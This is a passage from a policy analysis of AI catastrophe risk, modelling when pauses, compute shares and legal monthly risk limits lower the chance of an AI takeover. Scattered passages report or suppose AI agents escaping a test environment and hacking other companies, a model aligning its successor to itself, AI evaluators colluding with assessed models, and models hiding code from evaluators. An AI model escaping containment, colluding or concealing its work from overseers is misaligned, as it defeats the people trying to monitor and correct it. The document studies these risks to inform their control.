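A different problem arises if AI takes over the economy and nobody can make it spend more on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish between AI that is misaligned from the start and AI that starts with good goals but cannot correct them later. If there is a 50% chance at each step that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and, if aligned, that it cannot correct its goals, then doom has a 12.5% chance of coming from initial misalignment and a 6.25% chance of coming from the failure to correct goals. They note that Jones treats AI as a one-off risk, which leaves out the second, delayed path.

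One form of delayed doom is a slow build-up of side effects from growth, such as pollutants whose dangers nobody recognizes at first, or a growing risk that some event sets off a nuclear war. Under human control, or with an AI that can revise its goals, Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect society to respond as in the Kuznets curve, with risk rising at first and then falling. An AI whose goals are locked in might keep maximizing consumption and never pay for protection, in which case the hazard rises without limit and extinction is certain.

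In one of their versions, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

h = ε × ln C

Their figure for growth without an AI takeover is 1.75% a year, while full automation could push growth towards the historical 20–30% of Moore's Law. As an illustration, if ε = 0.001 and C starts at 1, where the hazard is zero, growth of 1.75% a year gives a cumulative risk of 8.4% after a century and 50% after about 280 years. Growth of 20% a year gives a cumulative risk of 63% after a century and 50% after 83 years.

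Growth at either rate ends in extinction, so a person who cares only about permanent survival would be indifferent between them. Most people would prefer slower growth, since it delays the point at which the chance of extinction reaches 50% by almost two centuries. Stopping growth helps more but leaves the existing hazard in place. If consumption stopped growing after a tenfold rise, the hazard would stay at 0.23% a year, giving an expected survival time of 434 years. Lasting safety would require the AI's goals to change, or someone to invest in protection despite them.

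Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so in their framework a pause has to come before it. A pause lowers the eventual risk only if people use it to make AI better aligned or better able to correct its goals. They find that a planner with γ above 1 would pay a great deal for such work, and might choose never to build transformative AI if nothing could bring the risk of extinction to zero.

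## Gan's model: what a pause does to state hazard and step hazard

A pause gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to the AI models already in use. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both effects into one equation for a single company building ever stronger AI. Gan's model can therefore give a date after which extending a pause raises total risk instead of lowering it.

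### The hazard equation

The model covers the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by Ḟ, the speed at which capability rises, gives a danger per month. S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (ln 2) to S halves both kinds of hazard.

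At the end of Gan's main scenario, state hazard and step hazard would each be 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research. By then S has reached 1.55, which cuts both to 21.2% of that level. The hazard rate is therefore (2.82 + 2.82) × 0.212, or 1.20 a month.

If the company halved its speed at that point, the step hazard would halve and the total hazard rate would fall to 0.90 a month. But each advance would take twice as long, so the danger per advance would rise by half unless the extra time added to safety knowledge. If the company stopped completely, the state hazard of 0.60 a month would remain.

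Safety knowledge, S, grows with the computing power ("compute") that the company gives to safety research. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. S then grows by 0.0861 a month, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Moving all capability compute to safety raises that share elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast.

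### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to about 40% under a "safety-case" regime, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The figures are judgments, and neither the group nor Gan presents them as estimates from data.

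Even the date of a takeover is hard to define. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover could involve many steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data center to the deaths of more than a billion people. A hazard model needs a single moment for the event, and choosing a late one could place much of the danger after the 18 months.

Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that AI makes capability research ten times faster by the end of the takeoff for the same compute. Gan further assumes that half of the cumulative hazard is state hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range.

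On these assumptions, the company covers 29% of the capability range in the first year, reaches the halfway point at month 15.1, and covers the second half in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, about 250 times as high. The whole first year carries a risk of about 15%, while a single month at the final rate would carry 70%. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. This result follows from the assumed shape of the hazard and the assumed speed of research, so it is not independent evidence that danger will arrive late.

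The model also needs a value for how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan treats the safety-case regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual level. He sets productivity at 0.0861 a month, the value at which such a pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, acknowledges that this choice makes safety research look productive. Besides giving researchers more time, the regime that the AI Futures Project describes would push companies to withdraw misaligned models, use safer but more expensive designs and pay for closer monitoring. In the calibration, Gan attributes the effects of all these changes to one year of ordinary research. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the fitted productivity would fall by about 30%, to 0.060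 a month. If it lowered the risk to 30%, productivity would rise to 0.117.

### What a month of pause is worth

Let A be the cumulative hazard from now until the end of the takeoff. Let w be the hazard of staying at the current model, which is its state hazard after allowing for safety knowledge, h(F) · e^(−S). Let m be how much safety knowledge grows in a month of pause.

A short pause of d months adds w · d to the cumulative hazard, because the current model stays in use. It also adds m · d to safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m·d), or roughly 1 − m · d. That saves m · d · A. The net saving per month of pause is therefore

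m · A − w

The formula assumes that the company afterward follows the path it would have followed anyway, at the same pace.

At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month of pause with the usual safety effort lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117.

Later months of the same pause are worth less, because the knowledge already gained has shrunk both the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still. The saving from a pause of δ months is

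[(1 − e^(−m·δ)) / m] × (m · A − w)

For a 12-month pause, the term in square brackets is 7.48, so the full year reduces the cumulative hazard by about seven and a half times as much as the first month alone. The reduction is 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511.

Adding up the remaining hazard gives the same answer. The year's pause raises S by 1.03, which cuts the later hazard to 35.6% of 1.386, or 0.493. The hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which is a 40% risk. Gan chose the productivity to produce that risk, so the calculation isn't evidence that a year's pause would work this well. The model is more informative about how other pauses compare with this one.

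The next table applies Gan's formulas to 12-month pauses that start at different dates, all with the usual safety effort.

| Pause starts | Capability reached | Gain from learning, m·A | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of first month | Total risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| Month 12 | 0.29 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 0.49 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
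| Month 17 | 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The later a pause starts in the takeoff, the less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the more dangerous the model that the company holds during the pause. A pause that starts after month 15.9 no longer lowers the total risk. One that starts at month 17 raises it from 75% to 90%, because the company spends a year with a very dangerous model when more than half of the hazard has already passed.

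The date after which pausing no longer helps depends on how the company uses its compute during the pause. The risks in the last column again follow from Gan's formulas.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Value of first month at the start | Pausing stops paying | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual | 0.057 | Month 14.8 | 57% |
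| Usual safety effort | Usual | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | 40% |
| Capability compute moves to safety | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | Month 16.7 | 15% |

More safety research makes an early pause much more valuable, but it extends the period in which pausing is worthwhile by less than a month. The state hazard rises so fast near the end that faster learning can offset it only briefly.

Whether a pause lowers the risk also depends on the split between state and step hazard, because a pause stops only the step hazard. With the usual safety effort, a pause would lower the risk until about month 16.6 if state hazard were a quarter of the total instead of half, and until about month 15.3 if it were three quarters. If all the danger came from steps, w would be zero, and a pause at any date would lower the risk as long as anyone learned anything during it. If nobody did, the pause would only delay the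 risk.

Gan's model probably overstates the benefit of long pauses, because research on the first model keeps producing useful discoveries for as long as the pause lasts. New knowledge shrinks m · A and w in the same proportion, so a pause that is worth starting is worth continuing for as long as possible. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual safety effort, a two-year pause would leave a risk of 18% and a five-year pause would leave 3.4%. In Bostrom's model, progress eventually slows, so even a productive pause should end at some point. Gan instead limits a pause to 12 months because a rival might catch up.

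### A pause in which nobody learns anything

If m is zero, the value of a month is −w, so the pause only adds risk. A twelve-month pause at the start would add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raise the risk from 75% to 75.7%. The same pause at month 15 would raise it to 86%.

A slowdown can have the same effect. Gan models a limit on capability research that stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and moves more compute to safety. The limit lowers the risk by 58.6 percentage points if safety research is as effective as the fitted model estimates, but raises it by 5.4 points if safety research achieves nothing. The risk rises in that case because the company spends longer at every level of capability and still faces the same steps.

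There is an exception because compute keeps growing during a pause. After a year, the company has four times as much. If it returns half of that to capability research, it moves through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, so it accumulates less state hazard there. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the company waits and removes 0.201 afterward. The risk falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A year-long pause lowers total risk this way only if it starts before month 12.8, because holding a later model for a year adds more hazard than the faster research removes.

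If safety research does work, racing ahead after the pause is riskier than returning to the original pace. With four times the compute, the company needs only one eighth of it to repeat that pace, and the pause then lowers the risk to 40%. If the company instead puts half of its compute back into capability research, the takeoff ends only 5.2 months late, and safety knowledge has less time to grow before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Gan's formulas then give a risk of about 52%.

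| Risk with a 12-month pause at the start (75% without one) | Safety research works as fitted | Safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company returns to its original pace | 40% | 75.7% |
| Company uses its extra compute to catch up | 52% | 70.3% |

The benefit of catching up also relies on Gan's assumption that step hazard depends on how far the company advances, not how fast. This corresponds to ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If new systems are more dangerous when they arrive close together, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit or make the pause harmful. The AI Futures Project raises a similar worry that international agreements, if they collapse, could leave a large stock of unused compute and lead to a very fast takeoff.

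### Early or late

In Gan's baseline, the best time for a year-long pause is the beginning of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project writes that slowing down matters most late in the process, when moving too quickly is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In Bostrom's model, it is also better to pause late, once the advanced system exists and researchers can study it.

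Gan proves that an earlier pause is always better than a later one of the same length if three conditions hold: safety research is equally productive throughout, its results stay fully useful for stronger models, and stronger models are never safer to keep in use than weaker ones. Anyone arguing for waiting has to relax one of the first two conditions. Gan therefore varies both, using a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety. After the pause, the company returns to its original pace. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

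| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Fall in risk, pause at month 0 | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

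A tripling of research productivity, the AI Futures Project's main argument for slowing down late, does not by itself change the best date for a pause, because an immediate pause of this kind already removes 89% of all later hazard. If the company waits until month 9.2, research is 22% more productive and the same pause removes 93% of later hazard. But 6% of the total hazard has passed by then without the extra protection, and the more productive research does not make up for it.

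Waiting to pause becomes worthwhile when early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it is lost by the end of the takeoff, an immediate pause removes only 67% of the hazard at the final, most dangerous level. A pause at month 9.2 removes 79%, because research is more productive by then and its results have less time to go out of date. The dispute is therefore partly about whether methods developed on weaker models will still work on much stronger ones. A technique for reading a model's reasoning might stop working if later models reason differently, while a general method for testing models might keep working.

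Even in the case most favorable to waiting, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, when the company has covered only 18% of the capability range and 94% of the hazard is still ahead. Pausing immediately would be 3.1 percentage points worse. If the takeoff lasted 36 months, the best start in that case would be month 26.1, when the company would still have covered only about a quarter of the capability range, and pausing immediately would be 6.2 points worse.

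The AI Futures Project also broadly agrees with Gan on when to start pacing, but differs on which levels of capability should get the most time. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where AI fully automates coding, which is month 0 in Gan's model, and some of its members would start now. It objects to rules that hold capability research to a fixed share of compute, because these add most of their extra time at low levels of capability.

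The group also gives practical reasons not to wait for the ideal moment. A government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the milestone when it has already passed more dangerous ones. Such a delay matters in Gan's model because a pause that starts in the last few weeks of the takeoff raises the risk.

Gan and Bostrom disagree largely because their models place the danger at different points. Bostrom's basic versions put all the AI risk at the launch. In Gan's terms, w is then zero and the hazard still ahead does not shrink until the launch. Delaying the pause until research improves then loses no protection, so any rise in research productivity favors a later pause. In Gan's model, every advance along the way carries its own danger, and so does every month with an advanced model in use. Evidence about how much harm AI systems can do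 inside a company, before any public release, would therefore be directly relevant to when to pause.

### If the danger outlasts the takeoff

Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under human control can help align its successors. This is the model's exit to safety, and the results depend heavily on it.

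Suppose instead that the final model's state hazard of 0.60 a month continues after the takeoff and falls only through ordinary safety research, by 8.3% a month. That adds 6.95 to the cumulative hazard, five times as much as the whole takeoff, and brings the total risk at full speed to 99.98%, as Gan reports. If the hazard after the takeoff is a quarter as high and falls at the same pace, the total is 95.6%.

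Late pauses are more useful if the danger lasts, because the knowledge they produce protects everyone for longer. With the usual safety effort, a pause would be worthwhile until about month 17 if a quarter of the hazard continued, and throughout the takeoff if all of it did. An early pause would still reduce the risk more, but a single year would not be enough in either case. By Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause at the start would leave a risk of 68% in the milder case and 95% in the more severe one.

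Gan also runs a version in which the 75% total includes this later danger, as one could argue it should. Gan uses this version to compare two policies that each delay some stage of development by up to a year. One is a pause that moves capability compute to safety. The other allows companies to use only older models for AI research, which mostly slows the last stages of the takeoff. When the full state hazard continues after the takeoff, the pause lowers the risk by 55.5 percentage points, almost the same as in the baseline. The rule on older models lowers it by 29.8 points, compared with 6.8 in the baseline, so the case for slowing the late stages is stronger when the danger lasts longer.

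### If the starting risk is lower

Many people would put the risk of a full-speed takeoff far below 75%. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The same people might give a higher figure for a full-speed takeoff, which these estimates don't specifically address.

| Risk at full speed | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
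|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with a 12-month pause at the start | 1.9% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 28.7% | 40% | 57.2% |

Gan assumes that the pause removes the same 63% of the cumulative hazard in every column. The table therefore shows what the original judgment implies for other starting points, but does not test that judgment.

Lowering the overall level of danger does not change the dates at which pausing stops helping, because it reduces A and w in the same proportion and m · A − w still changes sign in the same month. Someone who thinks a takeoff carries a 5% risk and someone who thinks it carries 75% could therefore agree on when a pause would help and disagree only about how much.

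The size of a pause's benefit still matters if pausing also has drawbacks. Gan's model includes no causes of catastrophe other than AI. If aligned AI would end those other dangers, as Binder assumes, their background hazard should be added to the hazard of pausing. A background hazard of 1% a year is about 0.0008 a month, which offsets less than 1% of the benefit of the first month of a pause if the starting risk is 75%, but about a fifth if the starting risk is 5%.

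### How productive safety research has to be

All these results depend on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and the available evidence on that is indirect. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. This suggests that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, but not by how much. Gan also reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, which measures effort rather than the hazard removed. To measure productivity in Gan's sense, assessors would have to say how much a particular piece of safety work lowers the hazard, which paper counts and test scores do not show.

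Gan therefore tests a range of values. In the table below, productivity varies while the risk at full speed stays at 75%. Each policy delays some stage of development by up to a year, and the company uses its extra compute to catch up after a pause.

| Productivity of safety research | Pause, capability compute moves to safety | Pause, all compute serves customers | Only older models for AI research |
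|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 92% |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 54% | 69% | 87% |
| Half | 40% | 67% | 81% |
| Fitted value | 20% | 63% | 68% |
| One and a half times | 9% | 58% | 55% |

The rule on older models lowers the risk at the fitted value, but raises it if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes. The rule keeps the world at the most dangerous levels for longer without putting more compute into safety, so its benefit depends on how much ordinary safety research achieves in that time. The pause that moves compute to safety lowers the risk in every row, but by widely varying amounts.

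Some safety research may also make AI more capable, in which case moving compute to safety does not fully stop capabilities progress. If a fifth of the safety compute has this effect, the pause that moves compute to safety lowers the risk by 48.7 percentage points instead of 54.8.

The formula for the value of a month implies that a pause is worthwhile if productivity m is above w/A, because the gain m · A then exceeds w. This assumes that the company returns to its original pace afterward. The threshold is 0.0017 a month at the start of the takeoff, about one fiftieth of the fitted value of m. It rises to a sixth of the fitted value at month 12, more than half at month 15, and more than three times the fitted value at month 17.

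An early pause is therefore reasonable even for someone who thinks Gan has greatly overestimated safety research, whereas a late pause requires some confidence that the research works. This conclusion depends on the first model being nearly harmless. If keeping that model in use carried a hazard of 2.4% a month, ten times what Gan assumes, and the hazard still ahead were unchanged, the threshold for a pause at the start would rise from a fiftieth of the fitted value to a fifth.

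## A legal limit on catastrophe risk per month

Gan's pauses specify what a company does but leave the resulting risk uncertain. A government could instead limit the risk and let each company work out how fast it can safely go. The AI Futures Project proposed such a limit in August 2026, about a week after employees of the leading AI companies asked for help preparing to slow down.

More than 1,200 AI company employees, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international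 effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The think tank IFP later examined the letter's claims and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It also found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies.

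### Three simpler rules and a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with rules that are easier to enforce:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. For example, companies could have to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so any capability research they hid in it would also help their competitors.
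- An age limit on the models that companies use for AI research, such as nine months since the end of training.

Auditors can check compute shares and model ages, but these are only indirect measures of danger. The fourth option is to limit the danger directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access to each company that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

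A company near the limit could slow down, withdraw a misaligned model, or switch to a safer design. The group considers a legal limit the best option if the government does it well. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), is also most interested in this option, though he thinks it is harder to implement.

### Where the 1% comes from

In the group's worked example, the limit reduces the risk of an AI takeover to about 40%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Dividing that hazard across three companies and the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff gives 0.95% per company per month, close to the group's "roughly 1%".

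But the limit is supposed to slow the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, a 40% total would allow only 0.57% per company per month. The group does not state which period it used, and the footnote to the figure covers only how to define a takeover. An 18-month period fits much better, so the group probably did not count the months that its own policy would add.

A monthly limit does not cap the total risk, which grows with the number of months. The table shows the total risk if every company stays at exactly 1% a month.

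| Number of companies | Takeoff lasts 18 months | Takeoff lasts 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 77.7% |

The companies' hazards add up because they are competing risks. A limit per company therefore allows more total risk whenever another company reaches the frontier, unless the government lowers each company's limit.

Takeovers that involve several companies' systems are harder to assign to a single company. If one company's AI took over by stealing another's model, assessors might count the risk twice or leave it out of both companies' estimates.

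### Why a flat limit binds late

The group notes that the early part of a takeoff may be less risky than the later part, so the monthly maximum would have to be higher than the 1% average. Gan uses a limit of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. He chose it so that companies that slow down only when they have to would finish exactly 12 months late.

At full speed, the combined hazard in his scenario starts at less than a tenth of this limit and does not reach it until month 13.1. By then, the companies have run an 18% risk of catastrophe without breaking the rule. Even a flat limit of 1% per company would not affect them until about month 11.4.

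From month 13.1, the companies stay at the limit until they finish in month 30. Those 17 months add about 0.83 to the cumulative hazard, on top of 0.20 from the period before the limit took effect. The total risk is 64.5%, compared with 75% at full speed and the 40% the limit was supposed to achieve.

Gan points out that the monthly limit and a 30-month deadline together guarantee only that the total risk is at most 77.2%, which is no better than the risk at full speed. He suggests that limiting cumulative hazard would control the total directly. To keep the total risk from three companies to 40%, each could be limited to a cumulative hazard of 0.17 over the whole takeoff. But a company that reached its limit early would still have a dangerous model, and stopping its research would not remove the state hazard.

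### How long it takes to meet the limit

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise to limit both monthly hazard and delay. In his scenario, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival overtake. The whole takeoff therefore has to finish within 30 months.

He first calculates how much safety knowledge the final model needs. Without any safety research, its state hazard would be 2.82 per month, about 57 times the limit. To meet the limit, safety knowledge has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.

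The next step is to find how fast companies can learn. If they gave all their compute to safety research, they would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the productivity that Gan fitted to the group's example, each halving would then take 2.9 months. The minimum time is

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 = 17.2 months

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth in safety knowledge.

That fits within 30 months. But if the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 times its fitted value, even the fastest possible learning would take too long. No policy could then keep both promises, however it timed its pauses. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee success either, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model.

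A stricter limit adds little time in this model, because halving the limit requires only one more halving of the hazard. At exactly 1% per company, the minimum rises from 17.2 months to 19.3. This assumes that the last halving is as easy as the first, unlike in Bostrom's model.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also gives a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is productive enough. For the first 12 months, companies use all their compute for safety research and develop no stronger models. They then "replay" the original 18-month takeoff, reaching each level of capability exactly a year later than they would have.

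Because compute has quadrupled by then, companies need only an eighth of it to match the original pace. They put the rest into safety, so they keep learning almost as fast as before.

This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The requirement is higher than 0.57 mainly because the final advance carries step hazard as well as state hazard, so companies need one more halving. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

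At the minimum productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%. At the fitted value, it leaves 2%, compared with 64.5% for companies that slow down only when the limit forces them to. Both paths obey the same limit and end in the same month, but the companies that learn first spend a year on safety research before the limit would have affected them. The limit alone does not require that early research, so a government that wanted the lower risk would have to require it.

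Customers would get nothing until month 30. They would therefore lose all the value of AI services over two years, but only 13% over five, because most of the five-year value comes after the takeoff, when the models are better and compute is more plentiful. Companies would also lose customer revenue for 30 months, which could slow the growth in compute that makes the replay possible, but Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule.

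If the government can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version that loses less customer value works. Companies learn for 7.5 months, then use 21% of their compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value and about half of two-year value, and the remaining risk is 8%.

Both versions depend on early safety research still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge became outdated by the end of the takeoff, the policy with a full year of learning would need productivity of about 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69.

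### When safety research is weak

A fixed division of compute determines how fast capability advances, so disappointing safety research changes the risk but not the dates. Under a limit on hazard, disappointing research delays the dates instead, because companies must wait until they have learned enough. Gan compares the limit with a rule that allows 7.7% of compute for capability research and requires 25% for safety. The comparison assumes a 75% risk if development proceeds at full speed.

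| Productivity of safety research | Risk with fixed compute shares | Delay | Risk with the monthly limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 16% | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half | 40% | 12 months | 82% | 25 months |
| A quarter | 60% | 12 months | 95% | 52 months |

With weak safety research, the monthly limit raises the total risk above 75%. The limit lowers the monthly hazard, but companies spend so many extra months just below it that the total risk increases.

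This result depends on the table's assumption that full speed always carries a 75% risk. If halving the productivity of safety research also raises the risk at full speed to 93.5%, the limit lowers it slightly, to 88.1%, but causes a delay of almost 33 months and still misses the deadline by a wide margin.

The comparison also somewhat understates the limit's benefits, because Gan assumes that companies respond to it only by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety. The AI Futures Project points out that, unlike a rule about compute shares, a limit also gives a company a reason to withdraw a model that it catches trying to align its successor to itself.

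### Can anyone measure the risk?

The group compares its 1% monthly limit with aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the event would be far worse. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Over a year, one company at the AI limit would run a risk more than a thousand times as high.

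These industries can also estimate their risks much better. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on aircraft safety assessments, defines the hourly figure as the number of failures predicted over the operating lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flying hours. Even so, the FAA intended its numerical limits to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. Where it cannot determine a probability, as with equipment for emergency evacuations, it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Its definition of external events also excludes sabotage, which resembles what a misaligned AI might do more than a mechanical failure does.

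AI assessors have no comparable record of failures. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that many potential harms from advanced AI have never happened and nobody has thought of them, so analysts cannot even list all the relevant events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common numerical limits across companies but finds too little evidence on biological risks to support such a limit.

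Experience would correct the estimates only slowly. Suppose assessors report that three companies each carry a hazard of 1% a month. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 70% if they are right and 34% if the true hazard is three times as high. A safe year is therefore only weak evidence for their estimate, since it is about twice as likely at the reported hazard as at the higher one.

Whether a company may continue could also depend on whether the law uses the median or the mean of assessors' estimates. If three assessors estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% but the mean is 3.7%. A single alarmed assessor could stop a company if the law uses the mean, but not if it uses the median.

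The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to find their models safe, and doubts that an institution could easily resist. It also worries that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares would be harder to abuse this way, because they apply equally to everyone and violations leave clearer evidence.

Readers of the AI Futures Project post raised a more basic problem: companies can currently withdraw an assessor's access. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent. One reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of access. Another argued that no existing US law clearly authorizes rules of this kind and that an enforceable one would take four to six years. A third replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

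Under IFP's alternative, the government would identify kinds of automated AI research that are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, it would encourage companies to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Someone would still have to judge which activities are dangerous, but wouldn't have to estimate a company's total risk and decide whether it is 0.9% or 1.1%.

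### Low risk now or lower risk later

Even with perfect risk estimates, the limit could lead companies to prioritize the wrong work. The AI Futures Project concedes that its limit would encourage companies to keep near-term risk low, but not necessarily to do research whose benefits come later.

Suppose a company's hazard is 1% this month and its cumulative hazard over all later months is 0.3. It can spend its money on extra monitoring that halves this month's hazard, or on research that leaves this month's hazard unchanged but cuts all later hazard by 10%. The monitoring removes 0.005 of hazard and the research removes 0.03, six times as much. But an assessor who looks only at this month would credit the company only for the monitoring.

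A separate minimum for safety research would reduce this problem, and Mowshowitz suggests combining the two rules. Another answer is to look further ahead than a month.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI "evaluators" read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters over 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current or planned research went ahead. A high enough forecast would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

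Ordinary forecasts already allow for a possible slowdown, and making the forecasts conditional on research going ahead avoids this fault. The longer horizons also make a large difference. The next table shows what perfectly accurate forecasts for all three companies together would be in Gan's full-speed scenario.

| Date of forecast | Next month | Next 3 months | Next 6 months | Next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
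| Start of takeoff | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| Month 6 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 73.9% |
| Month 12 | 4.0% | 16.5% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

In month 6, the one-month forecast is still far below Gan's limit, although the companies are on course for a 74% risk within a year.

Abaluck leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly justify immediate action. If a 10% threshold also applied to loss of control, it would trigger a pause at the very start of Gan's takeoff, when a pause helps most. Three companies that each stayed at the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month would create a 30% risk over a year, three times Abaluck's 10%.

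Longer forecasts are harder, however, and nobody can check a forecaster's accuracy against a disaster that has never happened. Abaluck therefore wants to test the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as model release dates, the scores of unreleased models and smaller security incidents. In June 2026, he found that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. A month later, a model matched the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which meets part of his condition.

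The evaluators could also collude with the models they assess, so Abaluck would use several evaluators of different origins and hide their identities from the companies. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in secure environments and release only their forecasts and sealed explanations for regulators. Companies that hid information would face fines, loss of permission to train models, or criminal charges. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code from the evaluators, and wants the evaluators to account for that possibility in their forecasts.

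## Pausing while a rival continues

A national limit on risk does not bind developers abroad. Each developer adds its own hazard to the total. A developer that slows down lowers its own hazard, but it may also give its rivals more time to cause a catastrophe.

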